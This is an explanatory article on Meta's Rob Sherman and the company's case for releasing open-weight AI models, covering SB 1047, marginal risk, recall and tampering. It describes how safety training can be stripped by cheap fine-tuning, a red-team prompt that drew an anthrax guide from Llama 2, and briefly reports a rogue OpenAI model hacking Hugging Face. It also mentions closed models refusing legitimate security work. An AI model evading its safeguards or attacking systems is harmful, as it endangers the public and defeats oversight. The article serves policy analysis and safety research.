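# Rob Sherman's replies to critics of open-weight AI models

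## Who is Rob Sherman, and what has he said about open-weight models?

Rob Sherman is Vice President and Deputy Chief Privacy Officer for Policy at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2023 Meta has published many of its AI models for anyone to download. Its largest American rivals mostly don't do this with their best systems, and critics consider it dangerous. Sherman has defended the practice before a British House of Lords committee and in a letter to a California state senator. But much of the detailed argument for it comes from company papers and from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

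### Open weights and the objections to them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts text well. After training, anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets other people use the model only through its service. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse, ban users, alter the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights as files, and anyone who downloads them can run, inspect and change a private copy that the developer can't monitor or switch off. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training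 the finished model further to alter its behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Meta usually calls its downloadable models "open source".

Critics of open release make four main objections. First, a capable model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and the developer would have no way of seeing it happen. Much of the dispute over misuse is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other sources already allow. Second, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo its safety training, the fine-tuning that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Third, a developer cannot recall a release, because the copies are on other people's machines, and a flaw found later stays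 in all of them. Fourth, anyone can download the weights, including companies and armed forces in China, so an American developer may be giving its work to a rival state.

### Sherman's post and his evidence to the Lords

Sherman joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012 from the law firm Covington & Burling. His biography at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is titled *Rob Sherman* and describes his work as developing approaches to new technologies such as AI, both inside the company and in public policy. A first-person profile on the recruitment site Stackforce, also titled *Rob Sherman*, credits him with leading the policy framework under which Meta released Llama, a family of open-weight language models. Stackforce aggregates career summaries, so the profile deserves only modest weight.

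His longest public statement on the subject is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a 14 November 2023 hearing on large language models. He appeared beside Owen Larter, a policy director at Microsoft. When asked whether open or closed models better balanced innovation and risk, Sherman argued for open release, mainly because it widens access. He said that if building and running a language model takes a large data centre, very few companies in the world will have the chance to do it. He added that outside developers improve a published model faster than one company can, that testing by many people makes it more secure, and that governments and researchers can see how it works. His example was LLaMA 1, which needed very significant computing capacity until Meta released it and other developers got it running on a laptop.

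Sherman told the committee that open release also helps Meta, because people use its services more when they have better tools for making things to share.

Sherman said Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had declined to publish some voice-generation technology from its research lab because it judged that release would be a mistake. He wanted the committee to think of release as a continuum, and accepted that dealing with a risk might mean releasing a model in a limited way or not at all. That concession bears on what Sherman and Meta have said since, because it makes the argument about where a particular model falls on that continuum and who decides.

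Larter wanted governments to license the developers of the most capable models, but Sherman objected that only large companies could bear the overhead of getting approval in advance, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred a rule requiring companies to assess their own models against agreed standards before release and keep a record that a regulator could inspect afterwards. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, compared this to the auditing of company accounts, and Sherman agreed. He also complained that nobody could agree on what counted as a "frontier model", the usual term for the most capable systems, and said that defining risk thresholds should be a priority.

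### The 2024 letter on California's SB 1047

Three months later, in February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* describes its main provisions. The bill set a threshold so that only developers of the most expensive models would have to test whether a model could enable attacks on public infrastructure, highly damaging cyberattacks or mass-casualty events, or could help create chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear weapons. They would submit their results to the state, and lying about them would be perjury. The bill would also protect whistleblowers at AI companies and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms.

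The duties would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or that used more than a set amount of computing power. According to CalMatters (2024), the final version also covered any company that spent $10 million modifying a model. Besides testing, developers would have had to add guardrails against the harms they found. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

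Sherman sent Wiener a five-page letter in June 2024. He wrote that Meta shared the aim of "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models" but had "significant concerns" about the means. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted the letter at some length and described it as the first time Meta had publicly opposed state-level AI regulation.

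His central complaint was that the bill required safety testing for which no benchmarks existed. He wrote that it was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", and that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use. A benchmark here means an agreed set of tests and a way of scoring them, so that developers testing for the same danger would get comparable results.

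The point has some force, because a company that must report to the state under penalty of perjury, and that the attorney general may sue, has good reason to want to know in advance what counts as an adequate test. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, similarly told the state Senate that California should let NIST, the federal standards institute, finish its work and then consider rules tied to the result. But developers could test for dangerous abilities in 2024 even without an agreed benchmark. Sherman himself had told the Lords seven months earlier that Meta's experts had probed LLaMA 2 for risks including bioweapons. Developers lacked a shared view of how much testing was enough and what result should stop a release. That gap could be a reason to wait for the standards, or to legislate, since a legal duty to test would give companies a motive to settle them.

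The letter is more consistent with his London evidence than it first appears, because in both he accepted that developers should assess their models before release. In London he described a process in which everyone agrees on standards, companies meet them and document that they have, and a regulator checks. He objected that SB 1047 began with the second step, before standards had been agreed.

Sherman also wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Judging by SIIA's reading of the bill, opponents objected that developers would have to build a full shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for later uses they could not control. A company that runs its own closed model can shut it down far more easily than one whose model is on thousands of strangers' computers. In a letter to lawmakers quoted in ABC News' *California considers unique safety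 regulations for AI companies*, Sherman said the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe". He also warned of regulatory fragmentation, a patchwork of differing rules.

Sherman's last main argument in the June letter was that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener answered the same day, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." He added that some in the technology industry opposed any regulation of AI, however narrow.

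Both of Wiener's statements described the bill's text accurately, and hardly any startup spends $100 million training a model. But the statements did not quite address Sherman's argument, which was about an indirect effect. Many startups build on models like Llama because they cannot afford to train their own. If fear of liability led Meta to stop publishing weights, those startups would lose a free input without the law ever applying to them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the same fear among critics at a meeting where Wiener told a sceptical audience, "I support open source." So the disagreement came down to how companies such as Meta would behave. Meta, Sherman's employer, was hardly a neutral forecaster of that, because it would itself decide whether to keep publishing weights.

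Like Meta, Google opposed the bill, as did more than 130 startup founders together with the startup incubator Y Combinator. Researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Wiener amended it several times in response to criticism, and Anthropic offered its support if he made further changes.

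The legislature passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in the Senate in May and 48 to 15 in the Assembly in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom then appointed a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, to advise on rules for the most capable models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. His office said it "codifies these voluntary commitments".

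### Later statements, and what Sherman has answered himself

Sherman has kept speaking about open models since the veto, mostly about their benefits. In *How Meta Thinks About Personalization and Privacy* (2025), an interview with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he described developers who had used Llama to teach reading in India and to translate American Sign Language. He said Meta has no expertise in education and could never have built such things itself. According to the organisers' notice, a 2025 session with him, North Capital Forum's *Doing it Right*, would cover Llama in Mexico, countries' control over their own data and technology, and voluntary governance. He also praised India's startups in a Linux Foundation announcement about open-source AI in the country. He does not respond directly to the critics in any of these sources.

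Of the four objections, Sherman has publicly responded to the one about recall and part of the one about misuse. When the chair of the Lords committee asked whether a company could recall a model that proved unsafe, he said it depended on the technology, and talked about checks before release and the responsibilities of those who deploy a model. PC Gamer thought he had dodged the question. On misuse, he cited Meta's testing of LLaMA 2 for bioweapons risks but did not discuss cyberattacks. He has made no known public statements on the removal of safety training or on use by China, but Meta and its other executives have responded to those two objections. An early example is Meta (2024), a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in which the company argued that the country benefits when developers around the world build on American technology.

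### What Meta has released

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023 and released Llama 2 later that year. By August 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. Llama then faltered, and Zuckerberg later said of Llama 4 that Meta had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. Meta rebuilt its AI effort around a new laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

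Meta turned back towards open release on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a personal computer. It had trained them by distillation, which here meant training them on the outputs of a stronger model, Muse Spark. Chan (2026) described the licence as "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of American open-source AI, and Meta said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg kept the reservation that Sherman had made in London, telling the Sources podcast soon afterwards, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

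Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026 by releasing the weights as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many, but not all, developers pay nothing. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and said the model had met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights and said a full evaluation report would follow.

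## Do open weights make biological or cyber attacks easier?

Critics start by arguing that someone running a downloaded model at home can ask it for help with a weapon as often as they like without anyone else knowing. Closed services have protections such as filters on harmful requests. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that people who download a model's weights can usually remove such protections without much difficulty.

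Withers also worried that further training could make a downloaded model more dangerous than the version its developer tested before release. In April 2024, AI models had not yet shown sophisticated hacking abilities. He thought this was partly because little data on how people develop attacks is public. A state with a private store of such data could fine-tune a model on it.

### The anthrax dispute

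The best-known example comes from a private forum on AI that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted on 13 September 2023. In his prepared text, published as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg was conciliatory and agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". Then Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that his engineers had tested Llama 2. He said that, after some prompting, it had given them a detailed guide to making anthrax as a biological weapon.

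Accounts of Zuckerberg's answer differ. Two senators who were present recalled him saying that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that no such guides came up there, and that even if they did, they would be less detailed than what Llama 2 gave. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which relies on reporting by Politico, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and people laughed. Harris discussed the confrontation a few days later in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023).

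Neither man's claim does much to settle whether Llama 2 was dangerous. That depends on whether its instructions were correct and whether an untrained person could have found equally good ones elsewhere. Harris's demonstration, as attendees described it, showed only that the model would answer, and a language model can give a detailed, confident-sounding answer that is wrong. Zuckerberg assumed the answer was accurate and addressed the second question, but a web page on the same subject may be less useful than a model that answers follow-up questions.

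Harris's example may have been weaker than it sounded. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models were stronger than Llama 2, testified to Congress in 2023 that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of the missing steps towards a biological weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably". He added that systems two or three years away might well fill in all of them. On that view, Zuckerberg could be right about Llama 2 and still have no answer to the risk from its successors.

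### Meta's weapons tests

Meta did have evidence from its own tests. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, its policy chief, Nick Clegg, told Axios (*Meta's double-headed Llama*) that tests with requests for sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material had turned up "very marginal" issues, which Meta could easily mitigate. That October, in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) wrote that it had tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

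Meta gave more detail about its wider red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can correct it. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, Meta said that more than 350 people took part for Llama 2, and that over 2,500 hackers tested it and other companies' models at the DEF CON security conference. The experts' listed fields included cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing, but not biology or chemistry. Meta mentioned the weapons tests separately, without naming who ran them, and said it had since engaged outside specialists in chemical and biological risk to help with future releases.

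In these documents, Meta did not publish the weapons questions, the scores, or its standard for calling a finding marginal. "Marginal" could mean that the model knew little, or that it knew a lot that was already easy to find. Meta also did not say whether the testers had first removed the model's safety training, as a determined attacker would. The direct way to measure marginal risk is to give two groups the same harmless stand-in task, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and the model, and compare their results. Meta reported no such comparison, so outsiders can neither confirm nor refute its finding.

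Clegg also defended Llama 2 by saying it was not a frontier model. He said Meta was not trying to build artificial general intelligence and that its Llama models were "much, much dumber than that". That was a fair point about Llama 2, but Meta can hardly say the same of Muse Spark Open, which it has promoted as the most capable American open-weight model.

### The marginal-risk argument

Meta explained its reasoning most fully in its March 2024 comment to the NTIA, which had asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private. The comment has no named signatory and does not mention Sherman, so the argument is the company's.

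Meta conceded that safety problems can be harder to fix in an open model, because the developer can't send out a patch as a software company would. But it argued that criminals who find a weakness in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so its developer has to find the problem alone, while an open model has many outside users looking for faults. Meta said it had tracked dozens of bug reports, improvements and feature requests from Llama 2's users and had used them to change its next models.

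Meta then set out the marginal-risk test, which it took from academic researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. It proposed to assess the risk a release adds by comparing the release first with existing technology and then with closed models.

Meta's example for existing technology was phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. Phishing is much older than language models. A model can write convincing emails in bulk, but they do harm only when somebody acts on them. The best defences therefore protect the recipient. For example, a second login check can make a stolen password useless. Language models are also good at spotting phishing emails. Meta concluded that restricting access to models would do little against phishing and would take a useful tool from defenders.

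Meta argued that closed models do not reliably stay closed, because thieves or employees can take the weights, a company can release them by accident, and users can get around the safeguards on a service. It also argued that well-resourced attackers will use whatever models are available, open or closed, and that open models would soon match today's closed ones. Meta concluded that keeping a model closed did not necessarily make it safer.

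The basic idea is sound, because a government that banned an open model for giving out facts found in any library would lose the model's benefits and stop no one. But phishing is an easy case for Meta. Email services can filter messages, and a successful attack usually leads, at worst, to a theft or break-in that the victim can repair. Meta did not work through a biological example in its answer to the NTIA, although critics fear the greatest harm from biological attacks and nobody can filter those at the receiving end.

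The comparison with closed models also doesn't show that the difference in risk is small, because Meta said closed models carry some of the same risk but didn't estimate how much. A closed model's weights might leak, while an open model's weights are public. Someone who gets around the safeguards on a closed service also does so on the developer's computers, where the developer may notice and can fix the problem for every user at once.

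Meta's appeal to outside scrutiny has a similar limit. As Withers argued in his own comment to the NTIA, publishing ordinary software helps people find and repair faults that would hurt its users. But a powerful AI model can also be dangerous when it works as intended, because its user may want to do harm, and outside scrutiny doesn't remove that danger.

### The NTIA's answer and Meta's threshold

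The NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The agency used the same marginal-risk test as Meta and found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to watch for risks and be ready to act, but to let developers publish weights for now.

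This was a good result for Meta, but a provisional one. The NTIA wanted the government to support research, develop thresholds for action and, if appropriate, compel audits. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to acquire an ability that first appears in a leading closed model. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill, the government has that long to decide what to do before open models catch up. Open weights cannot be taken back after release, and the agency admitted that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the models concerned.

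In June 2024 Sherman complained that there were no agreed standards for safety testing. Meta set its own limit in 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework. The company said that if a model reached its "critical risk threshold" and it could not mitigate the danger, "we will stop development." US Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this commitment in a letter pressing AI companies over their promises.

How much the pledge restrains Meta depends on how the company measures the threshold and who checks the result. Meta made that judgement itself for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. In August, Zuckerberg had announced in an essay published by Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, that the company's independent directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release met them. That puts a check on Zuckerberg, who controls the company, but the directors are still part of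 Meta.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Assessing each model by its marginal risk can miss the cumulative risk, because every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten models come out in turn and each lowers the skill an attacker needs by 5 per cent. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available. Yet together the ten models have lowered the skill needed by about 40 per cent, without any developer having to defend a change of that size.

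Meta replies, in effect, that no single company controls the baseline of what open models can do. If similar models will be available anyway, as Meta told the NTIA they would be, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of release without preventing any harm. This argument is persuasive for a company whose model is no better than those already public, but much weaker for the company that publishes the most capable open model, since its release raises the baseline. Withers had singled out Meta in 2024 for its commitment to releasing increasingly powerful models.

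One remedy is to measure each new model against a fixed baseline, such as what an untrained person could do with the tools of a chosen year. A safety threshold avoids the problem only if the company applies it this way. If the company always compares its model with the latest rival, the threshold rises along with the baseline.

The baseline has risen quickly. Withers expected the gap between open and closed models to widen because training was becoming more expensive and the leading companies more secretive. Meta predicted that the two would converge, although its example understated the gap by comparing Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which GPT-4 had already surpassed. Meta's forecast has been more accurate. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says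 he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reuters also named models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as rivals to the top American systems.

These are judgements of general performance, which doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. A new Meta model adds less risk when strong Chinese ones are already free to download. But the convergence also shortens the warning period that the NTIA hoped to use, and it lets attackers run something close to the best available models with nobody watching. The US government can't count on voluntary tests to fill the gap in evidence either. According to two sources who spoke to Reuters, the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not run those tests on open-weight models.

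### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Another reply to the rising baseline is that defenders get the same models, so their abilities rise too. Supporters of open weights gained a good example in the summer of 2026, when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed models restrict cybersecurity work because a request to analyse an attack can look like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face therefore had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg cited the company's use of open models in his essay.

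The episode shows that closed weights don't prevent attacks, since the attacking model was OpenAI's, and that safeguards can hinder a victim's defense. It is poor evidence on whether open weights help attackers, because no attacker used them. Developers of closed models could also address the defender's problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions.

Meta was among dozens of companies that signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei answered it in a post published by Anthropic. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but he rejected the letter's assertion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, writing that capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials,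 while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, and Amodei acknowledged that people had raised this. His claim about biology is a prediction, and he offered no measurements for it in the post.

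Zuckerberg's August essay is Meta's fullest response on the subject. He argued that society stays safe when defenders have more power than attackers, and that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model. This is plausible for software, because a company or government that acts quickly enough can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before an attack. To help with this, Zuckerberg proposed that leading developers lend engineers to the government and give it copies of new models during training. He also wanted developers to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which they can do for a hosted service but not for a model running on a user's own computer.

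Zuckerberg was more cautious about biology. He wrote in Meta's essay that there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, and he suggested this might be because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He said developers should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models. He also wanted governments to tighten control of the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. Finally, he called for faster development of cures and vaccines, including quicker testing and approval by the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators.

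Both proposals would be worth adopting whatever Meta did with its weights, because they would also help against an attacker who used a closed model or no AI at all. Faster approval would directly address the delay that worries Amodei. But extra computing power can speed up vaccine design far more than it can speed up trials, manufacture and delivery, and controls on materials would help less if Amodei is right that ordinary materials may be enough.

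Zuckerberg also wrote that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". In biology, the first such example might be an epidemic. A company could change a closed model's service the same day, but a new strategy for open models could affect only later releases.

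## What if safety training is removed from a model that cannot be recalled?

The weights Meta has already published will stay in circulation whatever the company decides about its next model, and anyone with a copy can change it. Removing a model's safety training costs a tiny fraction of what the developer spent training the model.

Suppose a fraudster wants a chatbot to write to elderly people in the voice of a son who urgently needs money. If he tricks a closed model into helping, his requests pass through the developer's computers. The developer may notice them, close his account and train the model to refuse such requests. Every user then gets the corrected model at once, including the fraudster if he comes back under another name. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, but they run the altered copies themselves and can delete them.

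If the fraudster instead downloads an open-weight model and removes its safety training, the developer has no account to close and will probably never hear about it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the fraudster has no reason to install it. He can also post his altered copy online for others who don't know how to make one. Each objection therefore makes the other more serious. Developers could withdraw the altered copies if they were able to recall a model, and the permanence of the copies would matter much less if nobody could remove the safety training.

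### The senators' letter

The fraudster's request comes from a letter that the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) sent to Zuckerberg that June. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, signed it. Meta had released the first LLaMA in February only to approved researchers, but within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The senators reported that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which the user posed as someone's son and asked for money, but LLaMA would write it.

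Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that open models help outsiders find faults and that they stop a few companies from dominating the field. They also noted that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed system. But they thought that, for now, developers could update and control closed models more effectively, whereas open ones "will always be available to bad actors". One of their examples was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took offline, partly because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Withdrawing Alpaca did not remove the copies of LLaMA already on other people's computers.

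The senators objected that the model's release could not be undone. They did not discuss the removal of safety training, and by their account the first LLaMA had very little of it. Meta trained later Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making, but Understanding AI pointed out that Meta probably could not stop someone from downloading a model and removing that training.

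### Meta's safeguards

The senators asked Meta what it had done to track LLaMA's spread, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems. In 2024 the NTIA asked more broadly whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. Meta answered that it knew of no technical method that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. This was much plainer than Sherman's answer to the Lords four months earlier, when he said it depended on the technology.

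Meta said that because it could not recall a model, it concentrated on assessing models before release and learning from outside users afterwards. It also offered developers tools to use alongside its models, such as Llama Guard, a separate program that checks both the user's request and the model's answer for harmful content. A company that builds a homework helper on Llama can use Llama Guard to block a pupil's question about making a weapon. Meta can improve such tools after releasing a model, and a responsible company can install the new version, which partly makes up for being unable to recall the model.

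But Llama Guard is not part of the model's weights, so someone running the model for a harmful purpose can leave it out. They can also ignore the guide for developers that Meta published with Llama 2. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a review of the guide by a Washington think tank, found that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers". The think tank thought even well-meaning developers might struggle with such general advice. It recommended giving each application a narrow job, so that a chatbot for comparing colleges could reject every question on another subject. That would help against users who try to misuse somebody else's chatbot, but it would not stop the fraudster in the example, because he is running his own.

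Meta's licence for Llama 2 also prohibited a range of harmful uses, which gives the company a legal claim against a business that openly breaks the terms. The licence is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud, and Meta can't see what that person does with their copy.

Meta's best reply is that it doesn't release every model. For Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, it released only a demonstration and a research paper, and it gave a small group of researchers access to the model. It was worried that people would use Audiobox to impersonate others. It also held back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Withholding a model works against malicious users as well as careless ones, because they never get the weights. But Meta has to decide using what it knows on the day of release, and it can't recall a model if someone later finds a dangerous use.

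Meta told the NTIA that it might give some very advanced models to researchers first, to allow time to find and reduce the risks. It had released the first LLaMA in roughly this way, but the restriction lasted only days. Letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers, as the senators suggested, would have avoided handing out the weights, though some research requires them.

### Leaks and theft

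Meta also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security" because their weights can leak or be stolen. It said that after a theft, only the developer has the information needed to limit the harm. It advised every developer to plan for the possibility that its weights become public.

That is sensible advice, but a closed model is still less exposed than an open one. A thief who steals valuable weights has good reason to keep them private, so a theft may give them to only one criminal group or government. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them. A leak can do the same, as LLaMA's did, but a closed model may never leak.

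Meta's own precautions suggest that it recognizes that keeping weights secret offers some protection. It told the NTIA that it treats the unreleased weights of its most advanced models as core intellectual property. Until it has assessed such a model, only staff who need the weights for their jobs can use them, and Meta monitors for insider threats. The possibility of theft is a better argument for testing closed models without their safety training, since a thief could remove that training too.

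### Responsibility for modified copies under SB 1047

If a developer can't control a model after publishing it, lawmakers have to decide how responsible the developer should be for what others do with it. In his letter to Wiener, Sherman called SB 1047's obligations on open-source providers "unrealistic", but it isn't clear from the passages the Washington Examiner quoted which obligations he meant. According to The Markup, he argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models like Llama, and Meta argued more broadly that developers would hold back for fear of being held responsible for every use of their work.

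Much of the public argument about SB 1047 was over its shutdown duty, which opponents thought would require a built-in kill switch in downloadable models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed amendments to exclude copies outside the developer's control. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

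The complaint persisted in August, when Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, criticised the bill in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She warned that companies might stop releasing models in the state, and gave the example of Meta withholding some advanced systems from Europe. Senator Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced them. He was right, since the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), limited shutdown to the training of a model and to models and copies "controlled by a developer".

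But another rule did apply to copies outside the developer's control. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a "covered model derivative", would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Derivatives included unmodified copies and some modified ones. Developers also had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Wiener's answer about shutdown therefore did not resolve the harder part of the open-source objection. Before publishing a large enough model, Meta would have had to consider what people could do with it after removing the safety training.

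The Assembly committee doubted that developers could meet such a duty in full, writing of guaranteeing the safety of fine-tuned copies, "It is not clear that this is possible." Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 computing operations to modify it, nearly a third of the 10^26 at which the bill began to apply to a new model. The committee compared this with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. Someone could therefore change a model substantially while its original developer remained responsible for it.

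Wiener promised to clarify that open-source developers would not be liable for heavily fine-tuned versions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. That would not have protected developers when someone removed a model's safety training, because removing it takes little fine-tuning. Read literally, the final bill's clause on fine-tuned copies covers only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried people most. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this, since the bill's definition of a modification mentions the removal of safeguards.

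Opponents sometimes exaggerated the standard of proof the bill required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agreed that nobody could guarantee a model would be safe in every possible use, but explained that the bill had asked only for "reasonable assurance". The final version required "reasonable care" and covered only harms that the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled. The bill also would not have applied to any Llama model available that summer. According to Understanding AI, the largest had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

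For a larger model, Understanding AI said that the only way to comply with SB 1047 might be to keep the weights private. It compared the duty to requiring truck manufacturers to certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, replied that if it stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

Mowshowitz's answer is persuasive for a model that could help cause mass casualties, but less so for one whose likely misuse is an expensive cyberattack, because the same model might prevent other attacks. Understanding AI found it unclear whether a developer could defend itself in court by pointing to such benefits. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, argued in its letter on the bill that responsibility should reflect each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. By that standard, the fraudster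 bears most of the blame for a fraud, but the original developer still has a duty, since nobody else can act before the weights are public. The developer can't supervise every copy, but it can remove the safety training from its own copy and test what the model can then do. Sherman's word "unrealistic" describes a duty to control what strangers do much better than a duty to run that test.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

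Researchers have also tried to build models that stay safe when someone tampers with them. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, so removing that training makes the knowledge available. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, so that they could compare these models with unfiltered ones.

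The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biological-threat text. The models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 fine-tuning steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. New America had warned in 2023 that a model trained without any violent language might not understand an instruction to avoid violence. The result suggests that developers can avoid that problem if they filter narrowly enough.

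Filtering would do little to stop the fraudster, because writing a convincing letter from a son takes no specialist knowledge. It suits biology better, where the danger depends more on particular facts. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, so it could help an attacker who already has the right documents. The models they tested were also far smaller than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed. Developers also have to filter before training, so the method can't repair a model that is already public.

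Attempts to make finished models resist tampering have a weaker record. In the 2025 conference paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined published defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence that passes its developers' tests may still fail against a different attack, and an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying in private indefinitely.

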